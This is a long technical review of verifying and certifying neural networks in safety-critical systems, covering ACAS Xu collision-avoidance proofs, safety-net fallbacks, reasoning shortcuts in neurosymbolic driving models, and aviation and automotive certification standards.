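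The standard networks provide little evidence about soft enforcement. Their developers trained them to match the tables, and Cordeiro and colleagues say the engineers behind the collision-avoidance software wrote the rules used to check them. Flinkow and colleagues cite ACAS Xu as a reason to train networks with rules, but tested their logics on images. A useful experiment would be to retrain the network that broke rule 8, adding that rule as a penalty, and to report the verifier's verdict and the network's agreement with the table before and after.

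### Why obeying the rules does not prevent collisions

Rule 3 applies when the aircraft are at most 1,800 feet apart and approaching each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they will meet in less than a second. In that time, even a strong turn moves the aircraft less than 30 feet sideways. If they are already at the same altitude, no advice from the system can prevent a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft at the same altitude come within 500 feet of each other.

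Rule 5 applies even later. Katz and colleagues tested it on the network for aircraft at the same altitude, with the intruder 250 to 400 feet away. By the definition above, a near mid-air collision has already happened, so the system has failed at its main task, although good advice might still prevent an impact.

Whether the aircraft get into such a situation depends on the advice they received over the previous minute or so, and neither rule restricts that advice. Rule 3 covers about one forty-millionth of the networks' input range. The networks could satisfy Rule 3 on every input and still differ from the table in a third of the situations that call for a turn.

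A sequence of outputs can also fail even when each output is acceptable. Suppose a rule forbids "clear of conflict" throughout the approach. A network that alternates between strong left and strong right obeys the rule every second, but the turns cancel out and the aircraft flies almost straight ahead.

Obeying the rule for the car in a crosswind at one step ensures that the rule applies again at the next, but the ACAS Xu rules have no such link from one second to the next. Katz and colleagues recognised this gap and suggested combining their method with earlier work on regions where collisions cannot occur. Damour and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, object that the ten rules are not explicitly connected to the system's official standard and are not enough to certify the system.

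### Following the aircraft over time

Closed-loop analysis includes the aircraft's motion. The network gives advice, the aircraft turns, and its new position becomes the next input. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) tried to prove that this loop never ends in a near mid-air collision. They made the system's task easy by assuming perfect sensors, aircraft that follow advice instantly and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed.

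Their program works backwards from the collisions. It divides all collision states into about 1.27 million groups by the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings, the last advisory, and whether the aircraft were already at the same altitude. If the last advisory in a group was strong left, for example, the program computes where the aircraft must have been one second earlier. It then runs the networks on those earlier situations and keeps only the ones that produce a strong left advisory. It repeats this step, and if no earlier situations remain, that group of collisions cannot occur. If it instead reaches a situation in which the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet (ten nautical miles) apart, beyond the system's range, it has found a complete path from a normal start to a collision.

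To keep the number of situations finite, the program rounds positions, speeds and headings before it runs the networks. A path it finds might therefore exist only in the rounded system. Bak and Tran replay each path with the original networks, and if no collision occurs, they round more finely and search again.

The search usually found a real collision within a minute. In one case, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the networks steered it back into that path. In another, the advice switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, just as the intruder's direction passed from −180 to +180 degrees. Both numbers mean "directly behind", but they are at opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran think this jump probably caused the collision. Reluplex had proved rules 3 and 4 for these same networks in every case it tested.

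They could prove that no path leads to a collision, but only if the aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second (about 1,100 to 1,300 km/h), which is faster than an airliner cruises. The proof took 32 minutes. At 964 feet per second, they again found a collision. The proof also covers only the system that rounds its inputs, but a developer could build the rounding into the aircraft and fly that system.

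An earlier paper, *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019), presents closed-loop guarantees for simplified networks. Bak and Tran describe one analysis that took 227 hours of processor time, for a simplified system with smaller networks and fixed speeds for both aircraft. With the same fixed speeds, they proved the rounded version of the larger networks safe in about a minute. A proof for one pair of speeds is evidently much easier to get than a proof for all pairs, but it gives no assurance at other speeds.

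The practical importance of these collisions is harder to judge. Bak and Tran also ran batches of 1.5 million random encounters, the number developers had used to evaluate the original networks. With both aircraft at the same altitude, a batch contained 17 collisions on average. With the aircraft approaching each other vertically, the average was 0.07, so a single batch had about a 93% chance of containing none. These figures don't estimate the collision rate in service, because the random encounters covered all speeds and angles evenly. In the same-altitude collisions, the intruder flew at about 1,100 km/h on average, which few aircraft do. But the backward search also found a collision with an intruder flying at about 430 km/h, an ordinary speed.

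A system with such faults may still prevent far more collisions than it causes. The original developers evaluated it by comparing collision risk with and without the system, and Bak and Tran's results are consistent with a large overall benefit. But their results also show that the networks do not always keep the aircraft apart, even under ideal conditions.

### Falling back on part of the table

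Damour and colleagues treat the table itself, rather than the ten rules, as the specification. Their hybrid controller uses a network wherever they can prove that the network agrees with the table, and keeps the table's entries everywhere else as what they call a safety net.

To find the regions where the network needs a backup, the method divides the input space into boxes whose corners are neighbouring points of the table. A box passes if, everywhere inside it, the network can produce only advisories that the table gives at the corners. For example, if the table gives "weak left" and "strong left" at the corners, the network may give either of these, but not "clear of conflict". A fast approximate verifier checks all the boxes first, and slower exact verifiers, including Reluplex, check those it could not settle. Boxes that fail are stored in the safety net. During flight, a check module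 determines whether the current situation lies in a stored box. If so, the controller uses the table, and otherwise it uses the network.

The study covered aircraft at the same altitude flying at 438 and 414 feet per second, which left 304,000 boxes. The fast verifier took about a quarter of an hour per network design, and the exact ones took 48 to 63 hours. The standard design left 974 kilobytes of failed boxes, which at 24 bytes per box is about 40,000 boxes, or 13% of the total. Two designs that Damour and colleagues trained themselves left only about 4 kilobytes each, or roughly 170 boxes. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) describes the same study but gives different figures for the retained parts of the table, 162 and 39 kilobytes. In both accounts, the safety net is small and covers one thin slice of the table.

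The tables list 12 speeds for each aircraft, which gives 11 speed intervals per aircraft, 121 combinations of intervals, and about 37 million boxes. At the same pace, the exact verifiers would need at least eight months of computing, though many computers could share the work. Damour and colleagues argue that the fixed speeds are the worst case most of the time. That may be true of the table's advice, but most of the collisions in Bak and Tran's simulations involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder, a combination that the study by Damour and colleagues leaves out.

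Damour and colleagues argue that the authorities already recognise the tables as part of a standard, so a controller that agrees with the tables meets the standard's requirements. They organise the evidence, including simulations comparing the hybrid with the original tables, in a structured argument with 120 elements. They conclude that developers could argue for certification in this way, but they don't claim that an authority has accepted the argument. A follow-up, *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques*, applies similar arguments to a draft industry standard and warns that parts of these arguments may have to change to fit the final text.

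The claim of exact agreement with the table is slightly too strong. In 87% of the boxes, all corners have the same advisory and the network must give that advisory. In the other boxes, the network may use the advisory of a different corner than the table would. More importantly, the hybrid inherits any mistakes in the table. Bak and Tran tested the networks and not the tables, so it is unclear which of the collisions they found the hybrid would avoid. Showing that the hybrid keeps aircraft apart would require a closed-loop analysis of the hybrid itself.

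Christensen and colleagues built safety nets for two simplified, open-source relatives of ACAS Xu. They ran each network on every point of its table and stored the points where it was wrong, rather than proving agreement over boxes. The best networks, with three to five hidden layers of about 50 to 100 units, got at least 97% of the points right. Together, the network and stored points were almost a thousand times smaller than the table for horizontal manoeuvres, and more than ten times smaller for vertical ones. The outputs are guaranteed to be fully correct only at the points of the table. Between those points, a network could still give bad advice unless the system first rounds its inputs to the nearest point. The complete ACAS X tables are up to 10,000 times larger than the ones they compressed.

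Boniol and colleagues question whether the system needs a network. They convert each table into a binary decision diagram, a chart of yes/no questions about the input in which identical parts appear only once. One of the five tables covers nearly 90 million situations and becomes a diagram with 483,638 nodes. The diagram gives exactly the same advice as the table, so there is no approximation to verify, and they report that it runs on the small computers that aircraft carry. Katz and colleagues say that a network's smooth scores sometimes outperform the table in situations that fall between the table's points. But if the aim is only to reproduce the table in less memory, an exact method is easier to certify than a network with a safety net.

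### Beyond five inputs

ACAS Xu shows that networks can provably obey sensible rules about each individual output and still steer an aircraft into a collision. The proofs are still useful, since one attempt at a proof exposed a real fault. But they support a claim about the whole system only if someone also shows that obeying the rules keeps the aircraft safe from one second to the next.

The positive results are much harder to transfer to networks that read images. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), which adapts Reluplex to image networks, takes the success with ACAS Xu as a sign that the technique could verify real-world networks, but much of that success depended on features that camera-based systems lack. The closed-loop search and the safety nets rely on covering the whole input space with a grid, which is feasible for five inputs but not for the pixels of even a small image. Safety nets also need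 a table with the right answer for every input, and nobody has one for street scenes. Bak and Tran could use simple equations of motion to compute where the aircraft had been one second earlier. For a camera, they would also need to know which images it could have recorded there.

A more convincing result for ACAS Xu would be a closed-loop proof that covers the full range of speeds, noisy sensors, delayed reactions and an intruder that can turn. The proof would have to assume limits on the intruder's manoeuvres, because no system can escape a faster aircraft that is trying to hit it. For a vehicle with a camera, developers could prove that it stays safe as long as the error in the network's estimate of its position stays within a stated limit. They would then have to show how often the error exceeds that limit on independent trips in real conditions.

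## Whether obeying the rule makes the system right about the world

The ACAS Xu networks receive the distance to the intruder, ρ, as a number, so the meaning of ρ in a rule is clear as long as the sensors work. A network that takes camera images has to work out from pixels whether there is a pedestrian. Proofs, violation rates and corrected outputs can all show that the network's value for "pedestrian" fits the rules, but not that this value rises when a person steps into the road. Researchers use the term "grounding" for the match between a symbol and the thing it names, and a network can obey every rule without it. The rules themselves can also be incomplete or false.

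### A car that stops for the wrong reason

The reasoning shortcuts mentioned earlier, in which a network misidentifies concepts but still reaches the right answer, can be dangerous on the road. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) describes a car whose network reports concepts such as "pedestrian" and "red light". A fixed logic program makes the car stop if either is present and drive on otherwise. Developers usually train such a system only on the correct actions, because labelling every concept in every image is expensive.

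Suppose the network learns to report pedestrians as red lights and red lights as pedestrians. Later, someone installs it in an ambulance, which may pass a red light in an emergency if no pedestrian is in the road.

| Scene | Network reports | Ordinary car | Ambulance in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian only | red light | stops, correctly | drives on, should stop |
| Red light only | pedestrian | stops, correctly | stops, could drive on |
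| Both | both | stops, correctly | stops, correctly |
| Neither | neither | drives on, correctly | drives on, correctly |

The ordinary car always acts correctly, so no test of its actions can reveal the swap. A verifier could also correctly prove that the ambulance never drives on when the network reports a pedestrian, even though the ambulance would still drive at people whom the network mislabels.

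### Counting the shortcuts

Let g be the true combination of concepts in a scene, α(g) the combination that the network reports, and β(c) the action that the rules derive from a combination c. The system always acts correctly on the training scenes if

β(α(g)) = β(g)

for every g that occurs in them. The intended solution is α(g) = g, and every other α that satisfies the equation is a shortcut. This definition assumes that each scene has one correct description and that the rules assign one action to it.

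Marconato and colleagues derived a formula for the number of shortcuts. In the car example, two concepts give four kinds of scene. The car may drive on only if there is neither a pedestrian nor a red light, so the network has to report that scene correctly. The car must stop in the other three, and the network can report each of them as any of the three. This gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 mappings, and all but the correct one are shortcuts. In general, M combinations that lead to the same action multiply the number of mappings by M^M. If the car also needs a green light to drive on, it must stop in seven of the eight combinations, and there are 7^7 − 1 = 823,542 shortcuts.

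Once the dataset contains every kind of scene, adding more images does not lower this number, but restricting the network can. If the value for "pedestrian" could depend only on pedestrians and the value for "red light" only on traffic lights, the car would have no shortcuts, because it could stop for a lone pedestrian only by reporting a pedestrian.

The count shows how many wrong solutions fit the data, but not how often training finds one. Marconato and colleagues therefore trained networks to add two handwritten digits, using every possible pair, and kept 30 that added almost perfectly. With DeepProbLog, which connects a network to a probabilistic logic program, 29 of the 30 had learned a shortcut. None did when the network had to read each digit separately. But street scenes do not come divided into objects, so developers would need another network to find the objects first, and its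 mistakes would carry over.

For larger sets of rules, even checking whether a shortcut exists can be hard. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) proves that ruling out all shortcuts is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast on every set of rules, and that counting them is #P-complete. Checking only whether any two concept values can be swapped can miss shortcuts that rotate three or more values in a cycle.

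### How well driving networks recognise the concepts

Marconato and colleagues also tested DeepProbLog on BDD-OIA, a dataset of real driving scenes with four possible actions and 21 yes/no concepts. The logic program guaranteed that the actions followed the rules. The table gives F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and are high only if a network finds most true cases with few false positives.

| Training | Actions | Concepts |
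|---|---|---|
| Action labels only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| With a term that spreads predictions over more concepts | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| With concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| With both | 68.3 | 61.7 |

Concept labels raised the concept score by 21 points but lowered the action score by about three. A developer who chose the system with the best action score would get one that recognises the concepts much less accurately than the versions trained with concept labels.

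Shortcuts probably do not explain all of the low concept scores. Even a network trained only on concept labels scored just 60.3, so some concepts must be hard to recognise or badly labelled. For left turns, annotators often marked the necessary concepts as absent.

The ROAD-R networks are less prone to shortcuts because they learn from labels for each concept. They can still label a scene incorrectly, and they can learn errors from the annotations.

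### Remedies and their results

Labelling the concepts is the most direct remedy, but it scales poorly. In the worst case, developers would have to label examples of every combination of concepts, and 21 yes/no concepts have more than two million combinations.

*Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) presents a method that compares each input with a few labelled examples of the concepts, called prototypes. In one digit task, where networks see only some of the possible pairs, a single labelled example per concept raised DeepProbLog's concept score from 4 to 96. In a task with geometric figures, the score rose from 25 to 94. The gains are impressive for so few labels, but the method assumes that examples of a concept form a distinct cluster inside the network. This is easier to achieve with digits than with pedestrians, who can be half hidden behind a parked car.

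Developers can also train on several tasks at once. The ambulance rule is dangerous when added after training, but it helps when included from the start. If each training image comes with the correct action for both an ordinary car and an ambulance in an emergency, only 3 of the 26 shortcuts remain. In all three, the network labels pedestrians correctly. It can be wrong about a red light only when a pedestrian is present, and then both vehicles have to stop anyway.

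Marconato and colleagues tested this idea by training three kinds of system on a few pairs of digits and measuring how well each recognised the individual digits. Systems trained only on sums scored about zero, those trained only on products scored between 38 and 78, and those trained on both scored at least 98.

Extra rules can have a similar effect. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) point out in their overview of research on shortcuts, *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, that the red/green rule helps to separate pedestrians from red lights. If a pedestrian walks in front of a green light and the network reports the pedestrian as a red light, it breaks this rule. This works only if the network recognises green lights and the training data contain such scenes. Where no green light is visible, a sufficiently flexible network could still learn any of the 26 shortcuts.

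If developers cannot remove the shortcuts, they can try to make the system uncertain about the affected concepts. A method called bears trains several networks to predict the same actions but different concepts where possible, and then averages their predictions. One network might classify pedestrians as red lights, and another might do the reverse. Their averaged prediction would be uncertain about both concepts but still confident about green lights. The ambulance could stop whenever the averaged prediction is uncertain about whether a pedestrian is present.

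A single network with independent scores cannot express that at least one of two concepts is present while staying unsure which, just as it cannot express "red or green, but never both". If it gives each concept a score of 0.5, the system is only 75% sure that it should stop. Training penalises this, which pushes the network towards certainty about one of the two concepts, whether or not it is the right one. NeSyDM, a newer method, fills in the concepts over several steps, so it can represent this kind of doubt. According to the overview, it matches or improves on bears with a single model.

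Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, encode rules and constraints in one matrix. They report that how developers connect the rules to the network is critical to reducing shortcuts.

No remedy has yet solved the problem for driving. The August 2026 version of the overview by Marconato and colleagues compares ten strategies. Researchers had tested four of them, including concept labels and prototypes, on BDD-OIA, and none prevented every shortcut. The other six, including training on several tasks, had not yet been tested there.

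### Rules that are missing

Even perfect grounding would not make up for a missing rule. Giunchiglia and colleagues kept only rules that held for all the ROAD-R annotations. They left out the correct rule "nothing moves both towards and away" because some boxes had both labels by mistake, and they wanted to keep the rules consistent with the data and the dataset compatible with its earlier version.

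A system can report that a car is moving both towards and away from the camera and still pass a check against all 243 rules. Proving that a network obeys those rules would not exclude this contradiction either. Giunchiglia and colleagues acknowledge that their list may be incomplete and note that in ordinary software development, the people who will use or depend on a system help write its requirements.

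In their 2023 manifesto, Giunchiglia and colleagues are more critical of this kind of compromise. They point out that the same data break the rule that a vehicle cannot be both incoming and outgoing, which any real driving system would have to enforce. They find it odd to train a network on data known to be wrong and then correct its outputs when they match those data. It would be better to use the rules to find and correct the annotations. Writing 243 rules took little effort compared with annotating 22 videos, so the effort of writing rules is not a good reason to leave the annotations wrong.

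A specification can also lack a label for something in the road. One ROAD-R rule requires anything that is crossing to be a pedestrian or a cyclist, and the dataset has no label for animals. If a deer crosses, a system that enforces the rule must either label it a pedestrian or cyclist, or stop reporting that it is crossing. The rule allows both, although wrongly calling the deer a pedestrian is probably safe, while removing "crossing" could cause an accident.

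### Rules with exceptions

Giunchiglia and colleagues left out the rule "pedestrians should cross at crossings" because people don't always do so. The manifesto recounts that in March 2018 an Uber test car, without trying to brake, killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across the street away from a crossing.

Strictly enforcing this rule would make the network less likely to report such a pedestrian. Suppose the network gives 0.9 to "pedestrian", 0.9 to "crossing the road" and 0.1 to "at a crossing", and we treat these scores as independent probabilities. The true description, a pedestrian crossing the road away from a marked crossing, breaks the rule. A layer that removes forbidden combinations and rescales the rest therefore cuts its probability from 73% to zero. The probability that a pedestrian is crossing the road at all falls from 81% to 30%. Three false descriptions now tie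 for the most probable: a pedestrian who is not crossing, something else that is crossing, and a pedestrian crossing at a marked crossing.

A moderate penalty during training leaves room for the exception. Suppose a training image shows a pedestrian crossing away from a crossing, with correct labels. Let q be the product of the network's probabilities for the three correct labels. With cross-entropy as the prediction loss and the product translation as the penalty, the loss for this image is

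−log q + λq.

A soft rule with a heavy weight can do the same harm as a strict one. For λ up to 1, the loss is lowest at q = 1, so the penalty does not stop the network from describing the scene correctly. For larger λ, the loss is lowest at q = 1/λ. Once λ exceeds 8, this is below 1/8, so at least one of the three probabilities must be below 0.5, and the network gets at least one label wrong.

The best argument for keeping some rules soft is that a rule about how other people usually behave can help a network when an image is unclear, but should not overrule clear evidence. Developers can enforce rules about the car's own actions more strictly, because the car controls those. They could also write rules that distinguish what people should do from what they actually do. Giunchiglia and colleagues mention modal operators, which can express this distinction, but choose a simpler logic for ROAD-R.

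Even the red/green rule can be false, since a broken traffic light may show both colours. A system that must remove one colour from its output would then hide the fault, just as it could hide a faulty camera.

### Are formal guarantees for perception nearly empty?

Marconato and colleagues concluded in 2023 that their results cast doubt on the trustworthiness of existing systems that combine neural networks with logic. Their later overview warns that wrong concepts change the meaning of whatever a verifier proves, because "the car stops for every pedestrian" becomes a claim about whatever the network reports as a pedestrian. *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (2026) says more bluntly, "Everything downstream of the concept is compromised."

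That last claim goes too far, because the ordinary car's actions in our example are all correct even though they depend on the swapped concepts. According to the overview itself, systems with shortcuts are still usable if people only need accurate actions that comply with the rules. The danger comes when someone uses the concepts to explain a decision, applies new rules to them, or runs the system in unfamiliar conditions.

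Work by Richards and colleagues supports a more optimistic view, in which a proof covers the reasoning and the remaining risk lies mostly in a component that developers can test separately. When a system passes readable concepts to a logic program, developers can inspect those concepts, and in their experiments this exposed shortcuts that accuracy scores had not revealed. The manifesto is also somewhat optimistic, on the grounds that stating and checking requirements reduces the risk of unintended behaviour.

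A proof about the rules narrows down what remains to be tested, but developers still have to do that testing, with labels for concepts as well as actions. If a network misses no pedestrian in 3,000 independent scenes that contain one, the 3/n bound supports a miss rate below 1 in 1,000 for scenes of that kind. The test must include pedestrians without red lights and red lights without pedestrians, because if they always appeared together, it would not reveal a network that had completely swapped the two concepts.

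It is also unclear how well tests of separate components predict the behaviour of the whole system. *Neuro-Symbolic Learning from Temporal Sequences in Safety-Critical Systems* (Lorello, Carnevali and colleagues, 2025) describes systems that classify images derived from sounds and then predict whether a sequence obeys a rule such as "event s always follows event p". The versions with built-in knowledge classified about 80% of the images correctly and evaluated the individual conditions correctly in 83% to 87% of cases. But they classified only 52% to 71% of the sequences correctly, when guessing would give 50%.

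This result partly supports both sides. Image accuracy alone would have misrepresented the whole system. But Lorello and colleagues measured each stage, so they could trace much of the problem to the part that tracks the rule over time. That part overfitted the training sequences, so poor grounding was not the main cause.

In a more decisive experiment, researchers would train many driving networks to the same action accuracy and measure their concept errors on fresh, labelled scenes. They would then add the ambulance rule and count how often each system drives at a pedestrian in simulation. If concept errors predicted these failures well, including in combinations of conditions that the concept test had not covered, developers would have good reason to test perception separately and combine the result with a proof about the rules. If networks with similar concept errors failed at very different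 rates, the separate test and proof would give little assurance, and developers would have to retest the whole system for every new set of rules.

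## What certification requires in aviation, road vehicles, medicine and power grids

How much evidence a developer needs depends on who has to accept it. Regulators mostly want a failure rate that is low enough given the harm a failure could cause, measured under the conditions in which the system will run. None of the four sectors requires a proof that a network obeys a rule on every input, and no regulator appears to have accepted training with a logical penalty as grounds for approving a learned component.

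### How aviation turns severity into a probability

American law requires any failure that could destroy an airliner to be "extremely improbable", and it forbids designs in which a single failure could do so. The figure of one in a billion flight hours comes from a rough calculation in the official guidance on this law. Airliners used to have about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, which allowed one such accident per 10 million hours. They then assumed, arbitrarily by the guidance's own account, that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures, and divided the allowance equally among them to get one per billion hours for each.

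Less severe failures are allowed to happen more often. The last column shows the development assurance level, which determines how strictly engineers must develop the equipment and software involved.

| Severity | Typical effect | Allowed probability per flight hour | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | loss of the aircraft, many deaths | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | A |
| Hazardous | serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10,000,000 | B |
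| Major | much higher workload for the crew, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Minor | slightly higher workload | 1 in 1,000, for reference only | D |

These probabilities apply to failures of aircraft functions. Engineers add up failure rates for pumps, sensors and computers, but they don't assign a failure rate to software. They treat software errors as design mistakes and rely on a strict development process to find them. Littlewood and Strigini objected in 1993 to exempting software from the calculation in this way. The exemption is harder to defend for a neural network, which can make errors even if its developers followed every step correctly.

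### Why learned weights do not fit DO-178C

For conventional software, strict development usually means following DO-178C, a 2011 standard known in Europe as ED-12C. It is voluntary, but both the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accept it as a way of meeting their rules. Developers break each requirement down into more detailed ones and link these to lines of code, so a reviewer can trace any requirement to its code and any line back to its requirement. For example, the line "if red and green are both on, report a fault" would trace directly to our red/green rule. In a neural network, thousands or millions of weights jointly determine whether the rule holds, so a reviewer can't trace the value of an individual weight to a requirement.

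Developers must also show that their tests exercise the code. At level A, they must show that each condition in a decision can change its result. For the line "if the intruder is near and the last advice was 'clear', issue an alert", this takes three tests: one where both conditions hold, one where only the first holds, and one where only the second holds. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that reviewers learn almost nothing about a neural network from this measure. Every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage.

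The program that runs the network is easier to handle because it multiplies and adds numbers in a fixed order, and developers can trace and test it like any other code. The network itself is also a fixed function once training ends. Bezzecchi and colleagues are therefore right that a trained model's outputs are neither random nor unpredictable, although *Artificial Intelligence*, a web page of the European standards group EUROCAE, describes AI as "fundamentally non-deterministic". Existing proofs about the ACAS Xu networks depend on the inputs determining the outputs.

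DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, lets developers replace some tests with mathematical proofs. A proof that a network obeys a rule on every input in a stated set could therefore fit into established practice. But DO-178C calls for requirements covering everything the software does, so one such proof would not be enough.

### What EASA asks for

EASA set out its expectations in a concept paper and published Issue 02 in March 2024. EASA states that the paper is not definitive guidance, but applicants can use it to prepare for approval until formal rules exist. It covers machine learning that assists people or works alongside them, and leaves more autonomous systems for later.

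Its central idea is learning assurance, which means planned steps to find and correct errors in the learning process and to show that the trained model meets its requirements. In Bezzecchi and colleagues' summary of the main objectives, applicants must choose suitable performance measures and test the model on independent data that reflect how it will be used. They must also show that the model tolerates small changes to its inputs and that converting it for the aircraft's computer does not make it worse.

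One objective, LM-04, asks for quantifiable generalisation bounds. Such a bound limits how much worse a network can perform on new inputs than on the data used to assess it, and the choice of data makes an enormous difference. Suppose a developer wants 95% confidence that the true error rate of one ACAS Xu network is at most one percentage point above the measured rate. With independent test inputs that played no part in training, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, requires

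n = log(20) / (2 × 0.01²),

or about 15,000 inputs. If the developer uses the training data instead, the bound has to hold for every network that training could have produced, because training picks the network that fits those data well. An ACAS Xu network has 13,305 adjustable numbers. At 32 bits each, there are up to 2^425,760 possible networks, and the simplest bound requires

n = (425,760 × log 2 + log 20) / (2 × 0.01²),

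or about 1.5 billion examples. That is more than three times as many as all five lookup tables contain. Researchers have sharper bounds, but fresh test data are usually the easier way to meet this objective. Even then, at one decision per second, a margin of one percentage point leaves room for 36 more errors an hour than the test suggested.

Results like these help explain why EASA initially accepts no learned components at levels A or B. If a wrong collision-avoidance advisory counts as hazardous, a network that issues collision-avoidance advisories would need level B and could not get approval under this policy. Placing a network inside a larger system does not automatically lower its level.

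Applicants also have to describe the operational design domain, which is the set of conditions in which the component may run. For a camera network, this could include visibility, the height of the sun and the types of airport. If the domain excludes fog, the aircraft needs a way to recognise it. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA lists behaviour outside the intended domain among the problems its proposed rules address.

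Soft enforcement counts for little under the concept paper. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, applicants who want to claim that their training process reliably produces a safe model should qualify the training tools, which means justifying their reliance on them. EASA prefers to rely on the fixed, trained model. A developer who used a logical penalty could document it as part of training, but would still have to show that the trained network obeys the rule.

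The objectives mainly support claims about rates. EASA is also exploring whether to accept runtime monitors and formal proofs about networks as evidence. It goes further in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, suggesting that AI tools that approved organisations use in their work may need no qualification if their outputs are fully and independently verified (EASA, 2026). EASA thus accepts the argument for checking each output, but its suggestion does not automatically extend to equipment on board an aircraft.

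### Proposals and drafts

EASA's first regulatory proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, turns much of this approach into draft specifications. EASA told Halldale that organisations would have to define the operational domain, show that training and test data represent it, and monitor performance in service. The proposal would initially limit how critical an AI system may be and bar safety-related systems from learning during operation. Developers would have to retrain them offline and document each change. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, went further, telling Halldale that authorities should hold AI to the same standards as any other aircraft system and that black-box systems are unsuitable for safety-critical use.

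None of the main European documents on learned components is binding yet.

| Document | Type | Status in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Concept paper, Issue 02 | non-binding guidance | published March 2024 |
| Concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | draft guidance | published June 2026, comments closed in August |
| NPA 2025-07 | draft specifications | comments closed in March 2026, responses pending |
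| Second EASA proposal | planned changes for each area of aviation | not published by early September 2026 |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | draft voluntary standard | publication planned for 31 December 2026 |

The second proposal is meant to connect the general specifications with existing law. EASA's terms of reference for this work, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, list the regulations it intends to amend, including those on airworthiness, flight operations and air traffic management. Bailey reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025) that the second proposal would follow in 2026. Ryan still described it as a future step in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* on 10 September 2026.

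ED-324, which SAE International calls ARP6983, is meant to do for machine learning what DO-178C does for conventional software. SAE International and EUROCAE began developing it in 2019. Their presentation to the FAA, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026 as the target for publication. A first ballot had already produced about 1,800 comments, and a second was planned for March 2026. In June 2026, EUROCAE (2026) still listed the standard as under development, and the working group's page now gives the end of December as the publication date. The group doesn't expect to publish its worked examples until June 2027.

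The first edition will cover only models that learn from labelled examples and stay fixed in use, up to level C. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the group could not agree on guidance for levels A and B. They state that a deployed model is either correct or incorrect, like other software, but they also equate safety in machine learning with performance at set thresholds and an accepted level of error, which is a departure from the approach of DO-178C. Because these criteria limit only the rate of error, a developer who meets them may still know of inputs on which the network breaks a rule.

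Developers who combine networks with logic will have to wait longer for detailed guidance. Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper covers only machine learning, although the agency's broader plan includes hybrids of networks and symbolic rules. Proposed Issue 03 adds symbolic AI, reinforcement learning and advanced automation (EASA, 2026).

### A cruise-altitude adviser in the United States

The FAA has started with individual projects instead of general rules. Its best-documented case is a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. The network replaces a conventional algorithm that needs much more computation. Collins and the FAA chose this function because the pilot can ignore the recommendation, which places the function at level D.

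Collins submitted a description of the network, its operating conditions, its data and training, and test results showing that it met its requirements. The FAA then agreed on how this kind of evidence could satisfy its rules and recorded the agreement in an issue paper, which it uses for questions not covered by existing guidance. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works at Collins, present this as evidence that machine learning can be certified through existing processes. The agreement settles what Collins has to show, but it does not approve a finished product. Bezzecchi and colleagues also do not mention any logical rule in the network's training.

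The FAA worries that ED-324 focuses too much on how developers build a model and too little on the model they install. It wants developers to set requirements for six characteristics of each system and then provide evidence about the deployed version. Two of these, expected error and level of confidence, concern rates. A verifier could prove a limit on another, sensitivity, which is how much the output changes when the input changes slightly. The FAA also distinguishes behaviour inside the operating conditions from behaviour outside them, and average performance on a test set can't show that difference.

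Runtime monitors are another option. ASTM F3269, a voluntary standard, describes how to surround a complex aircraft function with a monitor and a simpler backup. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a three-year American research project, assessed this approach among others but still concluded that safe use of AI in critical systems requires significant advances in certification.

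### Road vehicles

Three ISO documents cover different reasons why a car might report a traffic light as both red and green. ISO 26262, last revised in 2018, covers malfunctions, such as a memory error that changes a weight. Manufacturers rate each hazard by its severity, how often the situation occurs and whether the driver could control it. At the strictest level, the target for random hardware failures is fewer than one per 100 million hours, but the standard sets no such target for software. It recommends formal verification of software at the two highest levels but doesn't require it.

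A network can also report both colours when nothing is broken, for example because a low sun shines into the camera. ISO 21448, from 2022, covers this kind of weakness. Manufacturers look for the conditions that trigger it, decide how much risk is acceptable and derive a target for testing from that. They can then make a claim about a rate, although they choose the rate themselves.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds guidance for AI components. It covers safety requirements, data, a structured argument that the component is safe, and monitoring after release. Of the three documents, it is the most relevant to a network that fails at dusk because its training data contain few pictures taken at dusk. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can publish with less consensus than a full standard requires. All three documents are voluntary, and a certificate of compliance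 with them would not prove that a network obeys the red/green rule.

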